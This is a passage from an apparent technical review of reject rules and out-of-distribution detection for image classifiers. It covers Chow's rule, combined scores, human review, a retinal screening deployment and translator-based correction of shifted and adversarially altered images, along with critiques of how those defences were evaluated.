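This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970. With $c = 0.1$, one wrong answer is as bad as ten rejections, and the system answers only if the top class has a probability of at least 90%. With $c = 0.3$, the threshold is 70%. If the top class has a probability of 80% for each of 100 images, answering them all leads to about 20 errors and a penalty of about 20. Rejecting them all gives a penalty of 10 with $c = 0.1$ and 30 with $c = 0.3$, so the system should reject them only with $c = 0.1$.

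When some mistakes are worse than others, the rule compares $c$ with the expected loss from answering. Suppose a skin photograph has a 92% probability of showing a harmless mole and an 8% probability of showing a melanoma, and missing a melanoma has a loss of 10. Answering "mole" then has an expected loss of 0.8, so the system should reject the image even at $c = 0.3$.

Chow's rule needs the true probability that the classifier is right, but the system only has the classifier's estimate. If the classifier is right on only 85% of the images to which it gives 95% confidence, a system with $c = 0.1$ answers them at an expected loss of 0.15 each. Calibration methods bring the stated confidence closer to the actual accuracy, but some of them make right and wrong answers harder to tell apart. In *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested label smoothing, which trains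 the network to give the right class slightly less than 100% probability. On a CIFAR-10 network, it lowered the AUROC of the top softmax probability (MSP) for separating wrong answers from right ones from 90.13% to 81.41%. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant fitted on held-out images, lowered it only from 90.76% to 89.15%, so it is the safer way to prepare a network for Chow's rule.

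### Why a good OOD detector can miss ordinary mistakes

The best rule for separating clean from shifted images does not use the class probabilities. Let $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ be the probability densities of clean and shifted images, and $\pi$ the share of incoming images that are shifted. If rejecting a clean image and accepting a shifted one are equally bad, the system should accept an image only if

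$$\frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{out}}(x)} > \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

If half of the images are shifted, the system should reject an image only if its density is higher among shifted images than among clean ones. If only 1% are shifted, the density should be at least 99 times higher.

Zhu and colleagues illustrate the conflict between the two rules with two classes on a line. In a numerical version, each image has a single feature. The feature is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around −2 for deer and 2 for horses, and both classes are equally common. Shifted images make up half of all images, and their feature values are spread evenly from −10 to 10.

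| Image | Feature | Top-class probability | Density ratio | Chow's rule, $c = 0.1$ | Density-ratio rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical horse | 2 | 99.97% | 4.0 | answer | answer |
| Halfway between deer and horse | 0 | 50% | 1.1 | reject | answer |
| Far from both classes | 6 | over 99.99% | 0.001 | answer | reject |

The image at 0 is ambiguous, but clean images occur there. The image at 6 is very unlike a normal horse, but it is even less like a deer, so the classifier gives "horse" a probability close to 1. The decisions would be the same if only 1% of the images were shifted.

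The classifier in this example mislabels about 228 of 10,000 clean images. Chow's rule rejects about 680 clean images, including 174 of the mislabelled ones. The density-ratio rule rejects about 480, including almost none of the mislabelled ones, but it rejects 63% of shifted images, while Chow's rule rejects only 5%. Even a perfect estimate of the density ratio would not help find the mislabelled clean images, because they lie where clean images are common enough for the rule to accept them.

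The two rules' reject regions sometimes overlap. If the class means were −3 and 3, clean images would be rare at 0, and both rules would reject an image there. Zhu and colleagues use this overlap to explain why MSP is a fairly good score for both tasks.

Their experiments show the same conflict with real detectors. On the CIFAR-10 network, the AUROC for separating wrong from right answers was 90.13% with MSP, 84.72% with energy and 79.45% with ODIN, although the labels were the same in all three cases. On CIFAR-100, the values were 84.91%, 76.80% and 68.95%.

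Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, studied why energy outperforms MSP, using a ResNet-50 with 200 ImageNet classes and foreign images from iNaturalist. Energy separated the foreign images from all clean images better than MSP did, but it was no better at separating them from the clean images that the classifier got right. Its advantage came only from scoring misclassified clean images closer to correctly classified ones, much as the maximum logit does, so a filter that rejects images by energy lets through more misclassified images than one that uses MSP.

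### Risk-coverage curves

A risk-coverage curve shows how a reject rule performs at every threshold. The tester sorts the images from most to least trusted and accepts them one by one. After each image, the horizontal axis gives the coverage (the share of images accepted so far) and the vertical axis gives the risk (the share of accepted images with a wrong answer). The area under the curve (AURC) is roughly the average risk over all coverages, so lower is better.

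Suppose a test has ten images, and the classifier is wrong on the fifth, ninth and tenth in the sorted order. The fifth is a kangaroo that it confidently labels "deer".

| Coverage | Wrong answers accepted | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 of 4 | 0% |
| 50% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 80% | 1 of 8 | 12.5% |
| 90% | 2 of 9 | 22.2% |
| 100% | 3 of 10 | 30% |

An operator who tolerates a risk of 15% can let the classifier label 80% of the images. With a limit of 10%, coverage falls to 40%, because the kangaroo ranks above three images that the classifier gets right. If people can review only one image in ten, coverage has to be at least 90% and the risk is 22.2%.

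The average of the ten risks, the AURC, is 11.6%. A perfect order, with the three misclassified images last, would still have an AURC of 6.5%, because the last steps have to include those images. AURC therefore measures the classifier's accuracy as well as the reject rule. Zhu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classifies 94.30% of clean images correctly, so a perfect order would give an AURC of 1.65 per thousand. The AURC was 9.52 per thousand with MSP and 15.13 with energy.

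AURC also gives weight to coverages at which no operator would run the system. A rule with a slightly worse area may be better at 90% coverage, so the risk at the intended coverage is a more useful basis for choosing a rule. The test should also contain about the same proportion of shifted images as expected in use. Xia and Bouganis found that MSP was the best score when most errors came from clean images, and that other scores did better as foreign images became more common or errors on them were penalized more heavily.

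### Rules that combine both scores

A system that receives both ambiguous and foreign images needs both kinds of information. Suppose that answering a shifted image costs $m$ on average, and rejecting one costs nothing. For a given image, rejecting is then cheaper than answering if

$$\big(1 - p_{\max}(x)\big) + \frac{m\,\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} > c.$$

The first term is the expected cost if the image is clean, and the second adds the risk that it is shifted. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) prove in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* that a rule of this form is optimal, although they scale the costs differently. The rule reduces to Chow's rule when $m = 0$ and to a density-ratio rule when the first term is removed.

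For example, when $c = 0.1$, $m = 1$ and 1% of images are shifted, an image might have a top-class probability of 93% and a density five times as high among shifted images as among clean ones. The two terms are then 0.07 and 0.05. Their sum, 0.12, exceeds $c$, so the system should reject the image. Two separate filters, each with a limit of 0.1, would both accept it.

For images of kangaroos, $m = 1$ because every answer is wrong. For photographs taken at dusk, $m$ is the classifier's error rate on them. If rejecting a shifted image also carries a penalty $c$, for example because a person has to look at it, then $m - c$ replaces $m$ in the formula. If the classifier is wrong on 30% of dusk photographs and $c = 0.3$, then $m - c$ is zero, the second term disappears, and the system has no reason to reject a photograph just because it was taken at dusk. With $c = 0.1$, it still has some reason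 to do so.

In some cases, no threshold on MSP can replace the combined rule. Narasimhan and colleagues describe one in which all known classes are always equally likely. With ten known classes, the softmax gives each 10%, whether the chance that the image shows an unknown class is 1% or 99%.

In practice, the operator rarely knows the density of shifted images. SIRC, the method of Xia and Bouganis, replaces the density ratio with a second score $u(x)$ from the classifier's features, which should be lower for foreign images. Written so that a high value means rejection, the combined score is

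$$s_{\text{SIRC}}(x) = \big(1 - p_{\max}(x)\big)\big(1 + e^{-b\,(u(x)-a)}\big).$$

If $u$ has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ on clean images, Xia and Bouganis set $a = \mu - 3\sigma$ and $b = 1/\sigma$. For an image with an average $u$, the second factor is 1.05, so the score is almost the same as with MSP alone. For an image with $u$ six standard deviations below the mean, the factor is about 21, so a confidence of 98% gives the same score as a confidence of 60% on an image with an average $u$.

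The next table gives results for the network with 200 classes. Each threshold accepts 95% of the clean images that the network classifies correctly. The foreign images come from nine datasets. SIRC combines MSP with the residual, which is the part of the feature vector outside the main directions of the clean data.

| Score | Misclassified clean images accepted | Foreign images accepted |
|---|---|---|
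| MSP | 52.1% | 43.3% |
| Energy | 69.8% | 35.3% |
| ViM | 78.1% | 38.1% |
| SIRC | 52.1% | 35.0% |

SIRC rejects as many foreign images as the energy score does, and accepts no more misclassified images than MSP. It still accepts more than half of the clean images that the classifier gets wrong, so combining scores does not solve the problem of confident errors.

Because SIRC multiplies its two parts, an image with a top probability very close to 100% keeps a low score even if its features are strange. The optimal rule adds them, so either part alone can cause a rejection. *SCOD* (Franc, Paplham and Prusa, 2024) derives the same kind of sum for an operator who sets a minimum share of clean images to accept. The weight in this sum does not depend on how common shifted images are, which operators usually don't know.

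They prove that, as with detection alone, clean images are not always enough to learn a nearly optimal rule. Their method, POSCOD, also uses unlabelled images recorded during operation, an unknown share of which are foreign. It trains a simple classifier to tell the labelled clean images from the recorded ones, then computes the density ratio from the classifier's output.

Franc and colleagues tested POSCOD on an ImageNet classifier with SSB-hard, a set of unknown classes that are hard to detect. Their measure gives equal weight to the error rate on accepted clean images and the share of foreign images accepted, and averages over all thresholds. MSP scored 17.47% and POSCOD 6.37%, where lower is better. The estimated density ratio alone scored 14.25%, and SIRC with the same estimate scored 14.27%. Most of POSCOD's improvement over MSP therefore came from adding the two parts.

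The test favoured POSCOD because half of the recorded images were foreign and came from the same dataset as the foreign test images. Narasimhan and colleagues instead used different datasets for a CIFAR-100 classifier, training one version of their rule on a mixture that included random photographs and testing it on house numbers. Its cost-weighted AURC was 0.289, which was better than MSP's 0.318 but worse than the 0.204 of a version that used only clean images. Recorded images are therefore most useful when the foreign images stay much the same over time.

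Using only clean images is also risky, because the second score may not suit the foreign images that arrive. On an ImageNet classifier, the rule with the residual beat MSP on five of eight foreign datasets and did worse on three. Its cost-weighted AURC improved on MSP's from 0.241 to 0.145 on portraits of celebrities, but worsened from 0.325 to 0.378 on ImageNet-O. SIRC with the residual changed these values less, to 0.178 and 0.327. An operator who cannot test on realistic foreign images has good reason to prefer SIRC, even though the sum is optimal in theory.

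### Rejecting errors under both kinds of shift

These combined rules treat foreign images as images of unknown classes. A system used outdoors also receives images of known classes taken in bad conditions, and should classify some of these and reject others. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, approach this choice with the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical statistical result that the best way to separate two groups at a fixed rate of false alarms is to set a threshold on the ratio of their densities. For a reject rule, the two groups are the images the classifier gets right and those it gets wrong. Heng and Soh report that scores based on this ratio consistently did better than existing ones under covariate shift.

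Zhu and Zhang (2025), in *TrustLoRA*, change the classifier instead of the score. They freeze its original weights and train two low-rank adapters, which are small sets of additional weights. One adapter is trained to give similar predictions for an image and its distorted copies, which helps with covariate shift. The other is trained to spread the probability evenly over all classes on a collection of foreign images, which helps with semantic shift. The final model adds half of each adapter to the original weights and uses MSP as its score.

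In the main test, a CIFAR-10 classifier received corrupted images mixed with photographs from other datasets. The rule should accept the corrupted images that the classifier gets right and reject everything else. Across 90 mixtures with the weakest corruption, the average AURC was 56.04 per thousand for a classifier with standard training and 28.68 for TrustLoRA. With stronger corruption, the values were 122.75 and 56.64.

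Part of this gain probably comes from better classification, because training on distorted copies usually makes a network more accurate on corrupted images and AURC also measures accuracy. Alone, the adapter for covariate shift reached 36.62 and the adapter for semantic shift 43.63. OpenMix, which trains the whole network from scratch, came close to TrustLoRA with 29.46. The main practical advantage of the adapters is that the operator can change their weights or remove them without retraining the network. Zhu and Zhang found that training only for unknown classes made errors on corrupted images harder to detect, so a single fixed setting will not suit every use.

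### Human review and fallback systems

A reject rule is useful only if something sensible happens to the rejected images. The filter in the earlier example flags 585 of 10,000 images a day. Checking them at one minute each would take one person almost ten hours. If the staff can check only 400 a day, the backlog grows by 185 images a day and reaches 925 after five days.

When the number of reviews is limited, each one is more valuable, so the operator can raise $c$. In the example with deer and horses, raising $c$ from 0.1 to 0.3 reduces the rejected clean images from about 680 to 230 in 10,000, but the rule then catches only 93 of the 228 errors instead of 174. The operator can instead fix the share of images that the system may reject, as Narasimhan and colleagues do in their experiments. This keeps the workload steady, but on a day with many shifted images the system will answer more of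 them. Where a wrong answer is dangerous, it is better to leave the surplus images unanswered until somebody has time to review them.

The reviewer's mistakes are also part of $c$. If a review costs 0.04 in working time and the reviewer is wrong on 6% of the rejected images, $c$ is 0.10. If many of the images are so blurred that the reviewer is wrong on 26%, $c$ rises to 0.30. Reviewing such images may cost more than it saves, and the system should ask for a new photograph instead.

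A fallback system can be a larger classifier, another sensor or a safe default action. Zhu and colleagues describe a self-driving car that relies more on its other sensors or triggers an alarm when its camera network's prediction is uncertain. A second classifier with the same class list may help with an ambiguous image of a deer, but it cannot correctly label a kangaroo if the list has no kangaroo class. Two networks trained on the same photographs may also make the same mistakes, so the operator has to measure the fallback's accuracy on the rejected images.

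### Retinal screening in Thai clinics

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) examines how rejecting images affected patients. Nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand photographed the retinas of people with diabetes. A neural network developed by Google graded the photographs for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can lead to blindness, but rejected those below its quality standard. This check assessed image quality rather than detecting unknown classes, but it had the same effect as a rejecting filter.

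In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%. Some clinics had no room they could darken properly, so their photographs were often too poor for the system. Patients whose images it rejected could leave without a result and be told to see a specialist elsewhere, which for some meant a long journey and time off work.

A clinic needs the rejection rate per patient to plan its work, but the 21% rate is per image, and screening covers both eyes. If images failed independently, about 38% of patients would have at least one rejected image. The true share may be quite different, because failures in the same room are not independent.

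A strict quality limit makes sense if rejected patients see a specialist the same day. It is much harder to justify if they have to travel and may not go, because a disease can then be missed. The value of $c$ therefore depends on the clinic, and developers cannot set it from accuracy figures alone. Nurses could retake the photograph, but this helped little when the lighting in the room had caused the rejection.

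### Taking another photograph

A new photograph is more likely to help if the camera settings change. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (Baek et al., 2024) introduced ImageNet-ES, a dataset of about 202,000 photographs of ImageNet pictures displayed on a screen, taken with varying room light, shutter speed, aperture and sensor sensitivity. Existing OOD detectors performed poorly under these shifts. The results also suggested that better camera settings can raise accuracy considerably without a larger classifier.

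*Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (Baek et al., 2025) proposes Lens, a method that chooses camera settings during use. It compares candidate photographs of the same scene by the classifier's confidence and needs no labels or additional training. The best settings for a classifier can differ from those that look best to a person, so a camera's automatic exposure is not always a good choice. For the deer at dusk, a longer exposure might capture details missing from the first photograph.

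Choosing settings by classifier confidence is risky if the object belongs to an unknown class. Lens selects the settings that give the highest confidence, and these may be the ones at which a kangaroo looks most like a deer. Retaking flagged photographs also weakens the filter. If it flags 55% of kangaroo photographs and the results are independent, 45% of kangaroos pass on the first attempt, but 83% pass at least once in three attempts. The real increase will be smaller because photographs of the same animal are similar, but the operator should still measure the detection rate over the whole series of attempts. Allowing only one or two new photographs before human review limits the increase.

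Recapture also requires that the object is still in front of the camera. It suits a clinic or a sorting machine better than a wildlife camera, and it is impossible for stored images.

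## Correcting flagged images with a translator trained on known shifts

A translator can make an image look more like the classifier's training data, even when the image is a stored photograph that nobody can retake. If developers know which shift to expect, they can train the translator on examples of it. The method is a form of image-to-image translation, in which a neural network turns an image of one kind into a matching image of another kind, such as a winter landscape into a summer one.

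### Training on paired images

The pix2pix method learns from pairs of images that show the same scene in two forms. Isola, Zhu and colleagues (2016) presented it in *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks* as a general method for image translation. For an input filter, each pair consists of a shifted image $x$ and its clean version $y$. Developers can easily make such pairs when they produce the shift with software, for example by darkening clean photographs and keeping the originals.

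The simplest way to train the translator $g$ is to penalise the difference between its output and the clean version, pixel by pixel. This tends to produce blurry images. Suppose a pixel of the deer's coat in a dark photograph is equally likely to have had a brightness of 0.2 or 0.8 in the clean version. The average squared error is lowest at 0.5, a grey that is wrong in either case. The average absolute error, called the L1 loss, is the same for every value from 0.2 to 0.8, so training with it pulls the output towards grey less but can still produce it.

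pix2pix therefore adds a second network, the discriminator $D$. It receives the shifted image together with either the true clean version or the translator's output, and estimates the probability that the second image is real. The two networks train against each other:

$$\min_g \max_D \; \mathbb{E}\big[\log D(x,y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1-D(x,g(x))\big)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y-g(x)\rVert_1.$$

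The first two terms train the discriminator to tell real images from translated ones, and the translator to make this difficult. The last term is the L1 loss, which Isola and colleagues multiplied by $\lambda = 100$. The discriminator can easily recognise grey patches as translated, so the translator has to produce a sharp value. The output still looks like a real photograph if that value is wrong.

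Isola and colleagues translated label maps of street scenes into photographs, then checked whether an existing network could recover the labels. It labelled 42% of pixels correctly when the translator had trained with the L1 loss alone, 57% with the discriminator alone and 66% with both, compared with 80% on real photographs. When the discriminator received only the output, the figure fell to 22% because the translator produced nearly the same picture every time. Correcting a darkened photograph should be easier, since it contains much more detail than a label map. But the same kind of test suits a correcting filter, because another network also has to recognise what the translated image shows.

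The method can work with few examples. Isola and colleagues trained one translator on 400 pictures of building facades and a day-to-night translator on images from 91 webcams.

### Training on unpaired images

Pairs are harder to collect when the shift comes from real conditions, since a deer photographed at noon will have moved by dusk. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) proposed CycleGAN, which needs only a collection of shifted images and a separate collection of clean ones.

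Without pairs, the discriminator can only assess whether an output looks like a clean photograph. A translator could pass this test by turning each photograph taken at dusk into an unrelated daylight scene. CycleGAN therefore trains a second translator, $g_{\text{rev}}$, in the opposite direction and penalises any difference after a round trip:

$$L_{\text{cyc}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert g_{\text{rev}}(g(x))-x\rVert_1 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(g_{\text{rev}}(y))-y\rVert_1.$$

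The full loss adds $\lambda L_{\text{cyc}}$, with $\lambda = 10$ in the original experiments, to the losses from two discriminators, one for each direction.

A translated image can show the wrong class even if the round trip succeeds. Suppose $g$ turned all deer into horses and all horses into deer, and $g_{\text{rev}}$ reversed the swap. If both animals were equally common, the outputs would look like a normal collection of clean images, and every round trip would return the original image. The classifier would label every translated deer "horse". CycleGAN is unlikely to learn this swap, because it has had little success with changes of shape. But Zhu and colleagues found that it sometimes exchanged the labels for trees and buildings when it turned street photographs into label maps. It labelled 58% of pixels correctly in that task, against 85% for pix2pix, whose L1 loss penalises such exchanges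 directly.

CycleGAN can also fail on content missing from its training images. For example, a horse-to-zebra translator failed on a photograph of a person riding a horse because its training images included no riders.

Another loss in the same paper, $\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(y)-y\rVert_1$, trains the translator to leave clean images unchanged. Zhu and colleagues added it because some of their translators turned paintings of daytime scenes into photographs of sunsets. In a filter, it could limit the damage when the detector flags a clean image by mistake. The CycleGAN loss that Amich and Eshete give for their filter does not include it.

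Both methods remain in use, for example in *Paired and Unpaired Image to Image Translation using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2025).

### Detecting first, then translating

Amich and Eshete combined these translators with SSD, the stand-alone detector based on self-supervised features, and translated only the images it flagged. They chose the threshold so that all clean images would reach the classifier unchanged.

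They tested the system with three classifiers. The first was 98.96% accurate on MNIST's handwritten digits, and the second was 95.19% accurate on CIFAR-10. The third, a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, was 83.58% accurate on 5,000 validation images from the first 100 classes.

Amich and Eshete trained the translators on 500 shifted and 500 clean images for MNIST, and on 1,000 of each for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. To save computing time, they used the same 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes for training and testing. If the images were spread evenly, each class had about ten shifted and ten clean training images. The same number of images spread over all 1,000 classes would leave one of each per class, so the results may not carry over to the full dataset.

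Training one ImageNet translator took about 25 hours on a data-centre graphics card. Retraining the classifier on adversarial images took more than ten days on the same hardware, but it used over a million images from all classes.

### Darkened and sharpened images

For shifts without an attacker, the researchers darkened CIFAR-10 images and sharpened ImageNet images. They trained a separate pix2pix translator for each shift.

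| Test | Clean images, no filter | Clean images, with filter | Shifted images, no filter | Shifted images, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, darkened | 95.19% | 95.19% | 50.33% | 85.97% |
| ImageNet, sharpened | 83.58% | 83.58% | 47.18% | 81.34% |

The system recovered 79% of the accuracy lost to darkening and 94% of that lost to sharpening. On 10,000 darkened images, wrong answers would fall from 4,967 to 1,403, compared with 481 on the clean originals.

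These gains are large, but each translator was trained on the same shift it was tested on. Darkening by software is also much easier to reverse than dusk. If a program multiplies every pixel value by 0.4, a value of 200 becomes 80, and multiplying by 2.5 restores it. Rounding loses only small differences, such as that between 200 and 201, which both become 80. A translator can learn such a fixed rule from a thousand pairs, and a simple brightness adjustment might do as well, though Amich and Eshete do not report a comparison. Dusk is harder to reverse because the camera also records more noise, the colours change, and parts of the animal may disappear into shadow.

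*A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally-Robust Models* (2022) separates natural shifts, such as those caused by weather or by objects that hide part of the scene, from artificial shifts caused by a machine, such as blur, noise and compression. Darkening and sharpening with software are artificial shifts by this definition, so the results give little support to Amich and Eshete's suggestion that their method could enable a self-driving car trained in daylight to recognise new objects at night.

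The 85.97% accuracy on darkened images also depends on both the detector and the translator. If the detector flagged every darkened image, 85.97% is also the classifier's accuracy on the translated images. If the detector missed a random tenth of them, the classifier would have labelled about half of those correctly, and its accuracy on the translated images would have been about 90%. An operator needs to know the detector's miss rate and the accuracy on translated images to decide which component to improve.

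### Why clean accuracy did not fall

The detector protects clean accuracy in this system. If it flags no clean images, clean accuracy stays at 95.19% even with a translator that turns every image black. Amich and Eshete also credit the detector with preserving clean accuracy, but they do not report what their translators do to clean images.

This missing figure matters when the filter flags a clean image by mistake, because a translator that has only learned to brighten dark photographs may overexpose a bright one. The operator should therefore run the translator on clean images and measure the classifier's accuracy on the results.

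Amich and Eshete do not say which images they used to set the threshold. If they used the test images, the absence of false alarms follows from the procedure and is weak evidence of how the filter handles new images. If they used other images and the filter then flagged none of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the false-alarm rate is probably below 0.03%.

Such a strict threshold works only when clean and shifted scores are far apart. In the earlier example of normally distributed scores with means two standard deviations apart, a threshold above all of 10,000 clean scores would typically catch only about 3% of shifted images. To catch 87%, the means would have to be about five standard deviations apart. A strongly darkened image may score that high, but a slightly darkened one may reach the classifier uncorrected. A test at several levels of darkness would show where these misses start to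 reduce accuracy.

Methods that change the classifier can affect its prediction for any clean image. *AR2* (2025) repairs an image classifier for one kind of corruption at a time. On CIFAR-10, seven of the repaired models had a clean error of 6.1%, compared with 7.8% for AugMix, an established method for training robust classifiers. On ImageNet, however, the clean error averaged 24.3%, compared with 22.4% for AugMix, and every repaired model had a slightly higher clean error than the unrepaired baseline. A translator behind a good detector avoids this increase in clean error, but the operator has to run and maintain two more models.

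### Results on adversarial images

Amich and Eshete also trained translators to remove adversarial alterations. They tested four attacks. FGSM changes the image in a single step, PGD takes several smaller steps, and C&W searches for a small alteration that changes the label. These three use the classifier's gradients, while SPSA uses only the classifier's outputs.

The researchers measured relative robustness, which compares the number of right answers under attack with the number that the undefended classifier gives on clean images:

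$$\text{RR} = \frac{\text{right answers under attack}}{\text{right answers without attack}} \times 100\%.$$

The CIFAR-10 classifier correctly labels 9,519 of 10,000 clean images, so a relative robustness of 74.43% means it correctly labels about 7,085 under attack, an accuracy of 70.85%.

The next table gives the relative robustness on CIFAR-10. All translators are pix2pix models except where the table names CycleGAN.

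| Defence | FGSM | PGD | C&W | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.48% | 2.41% | 0.01% | 47.70% |
| Adversarial training of the classifier | 53.13% | 41.15% | 0.52% | 68.41% |
| Translator trained on PGD, CycleGAN | 69.00% | 70.05% | 48.90% | 64.67% |
| Translator trained on PGD | 71.29% | 74.43% | 49.50% | 67.58% |
| Translator trained on FGSM | 74.96% | 78.95% | 47.44% | 72.70% |
| Translator trained on FGSM, PGD and C&W | 60.41% | 60.51% | 68.69% | 56.54% |
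| Ensemble of three translators | 73.53% | 77.33% | 49.81% | 70.38% |

The ensemble contains separate translators for PGD, FGSM and SPSA. Each one translates the flagged image, and the classifier labels all three results. The version in the table adds up the probabilities for each class and chooses the highest total. Another version takes a majority vote and did slightly worse. The two can disagree, for example when the classifier gives "deer" probabilities of 55%, 52% and 5% on the three translations and gives the rest to "horse". "Deer" then wins the vote two to one, but "horse" has the higher total, 1.88 to 1.12.

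The FGSM translator has the highest average over the four attacks, at 68.5%, and Amich and Eshete consider it the best single design. But an attacker can choose the most damaging of the four. Against that attack, the translator trained on mixed attacks keeps 56.54%, compared with 49.81% for the ensemble and 47.44% for the FGSM translator. By that standard, the mixed translator is the best of these designs, although it does worst against the other three attacks.

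It probably does better on C&W because it is the only translator in the table trained on C&W images. Adding a fourth translator to the ensemble might close the gap, but each flagged image would then need another translator run and another classifier run.

On MNIST, a pix2pix translator trained only on PGD kept accuracy above 99% against all four attacks, so the choice of training attack hardly mattered. On ImageNet, the pix2pix translator trained on PGD kept 77.96% accuracy against PGD but only 25.40% against C&W. CycleGAN was slightly worse against PGD, at 75.71%, but much better against C&W, at 46.03%. Paired training, which pix2pix uses, therefore did better on the known attack and worse on the unfamiliar one in this comparison. It is only one comparison, though, and the two methods were almost equal against C&W on CIFAR-10.

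The translator's large margins over adversarial training are less convincing than they look. Adversarial training should make a classifier more robust, but on CIFAR-10 it made the classifier less accurate against FGSM than having no defense. The same happened on ImageNet against PGD, where accuracy was 24.06% without a defense and 16.39% with adversarial training. These results suggest a problem with the training or the attacks, so beating this baseline is weak evidence for the translator. The paper also lists SPSA on CIFAR-10 among the translator's successes, although the PGD translator scored 67.58%, below adversarial training's 68.41%.

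### Missed images and the size of the attacks

In a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10, the detector flagged 90% of FGSM images and 87% of PGD images. The images it missed would reach the classifier unchanged. If the same rate applied in the main test, 130 of every 1,000 PGD images would bypass the translator, and the classifier would get about three of them right. Relative robustness against PGD could then be no higher than about 87%, even with a perfect translator. The reported 74.43% would correspond to about 85% on the translated images.

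The attack size limits how far each pixel value may change. For CIFAR-10, Amich and Eshete used 0.2 for every attack except C&W, which measures size differently. On a scale from 0 to 1, this allows a change of 51 brightness levels out of 255, compared with the usual limit of 8. However, they describe the PGD images as alterations of normalised data, meaning pixel values divided by their standard deviation. If 0.2 refers to those values, the true limit is probably about 10 to 13 levels.

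The unit matters because large alterations are usually easier to detect, so a high detection rate at 51 levels would not show that the rate is also high at 8. The ImageNet tests avoid part of this problem because they used a nominal size of 8/255. In those tests, the translators still raised relative robustness against FGSM and PGD from about a quarter to about three quarters.

### Attacks on the classifier and attacks on the whole system

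The attacks in the study targeted only the classifier, and Amich and Eshete describe none designed to account for the detector or the translator. The images were altered to fool the classifier, but when the detector flagged one, the classifier received the translator's corrected version instead. The results therefore apply to an attacker who does not know about the filter.

That is a serious limitation for a security claim. Amich and Eshete note in their review of earlier work that new attacks later broke several defences that transform the input, and that a second network used as a detector can have the same weakness as the first. Their own detector and translator are also neural networks, so they may have this weakness too.

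The researchers ran one test of an adaptive attacker, who makes alterations so small that the detector might miss them. They applied FGSM at sizes below 0.05 to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The OOD score stayed above the threshold down to a size of 0.001, and below that size the classifier was still more than 94% accurate. They conclude that their system resists such an attacker.

The test supports a narrower conclusion. It varies the size of the alteration, but FGSM still sets the direction only to mislead the classifier, not to keep the OOD score low. The test also gives only one score for each attack size. If that score is an average, it may be above the threshold even though many individual images score below it, which would fit the 10% to 13% of images that the detector missed in the preliminary experiment.

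The result at 0.001 is also surprising. On a scale from 0 to 1, this is about a quarter of one brightness level, and saving the image in an ordinary format could remove the alteration. Clean photographs differ from each other far more than that, yet the detector supposedly flags these images and no clean ones. It may be detecting a difference in how the altered and clean images were processed. The researchers could check this by sending clean images through the same steps as the altered ones, with an alteration of zero.

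A stronger evaluation would assume that the attacker knows the classifier, the detector, the threshold and the translator, and would score the final answer of the whole system. Testers should count wrong answers on images that passed the detector separately from wrong answers after translation, because the two failures need different remedies. They should also use several kinds of attack and increase the permitted size of the changes to the image until accuracy collapses. If it never does, the attack is probably not working, since an attacker allowed unlimited changes could replace the entire picture.

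### Shifts that the translator has not learned

The differences between attacks are consistent with *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness*, which notes that robustness to one type of attack often fails to transfer to others. It trains classifiers to be about equally robust to every attack seen in training. A translator has the same difficulty with natural shifts, since training it to brighten dark images doesn't teach it to remove rain or motion blur.

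Amich and Eshete suggest extending the ensemble with translators for blur and other natural shifts. The filter would still have no basis for choosing among them, because the OOD score does not identify the shift. Suppose it has translators for darkness, blur and PGD. For the deer at dusk, the darkness translator may produce an image that the classifier labels "deer", while the other two leave the scene dark and the classifier labels their outputs "horse". A majority vote would then choose "horse". The more specialised translators the operator adds, the more often the suitable one is in the minority. Summing the classifier's probabilities across the translated images helps only if the classifier is more confident after the right translation than after the wrong ones.

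Simple filters need no training images, but they also suit only some shifts. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) uses two in its experiments on the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C: a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of a 3 × 3 neighbourhood, and a sharpening filter. Sharpening may help with a blurred photograph, but it is the same kind of change that reduced accuracy to 47.18% in Amich and Eshete's ImageNet test. The 2026 experiments use several versions of each image instead of relying on one restored version. In one combination, the two filtered versions each contribute a sixth of the final logits, and the unfiltered image and its mirror image together contribute half.

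Another approach is to train or run the restoration with classification in mind, since the pix2pix and CycleGAN losses do not include the class label. *Joint Enhancement and Classification using Coupled Diffusion Models of Signals and Logits* (2026) restores the image and estimates the classifier's logits together, using each to guide the other. Two closely coupled versions were the most robust on artificially corrupted MNIST and CIFAR images, while a version that runs the two processes in parallel scaled better to ImageNet pictures reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. Guiding the restoration with logits is risky for images of unknown classes, because a confident "deer" label could make a picture of a kangaroo look more like a deer.

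For images that the translator cannot bring close to the training data, Amich and Eshete suggest withholding the classifier's prediction. *Attention-Based Preprocessing Framework for Improving Rare Transient Classification* (2025) applies a similar check to telescope images. Its system flags poor images, repairs them with pixels from good images of the same part of the sky, then repeats the quality check and removes any that still fail. This saved 91 poor images for the training set. The repairs use real exposures of the same field, whereas pix2pix and CycleGAN have to infer missing details from other scenes.

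No one can collect examples of every shift in advance for a system that receives images from many sources. *Distribution Shift Inversion for Out of Distribution Prediction* (2023) therefore trains its translator only on the classifier's training distribution and applies it to shifts that were not in its training data.

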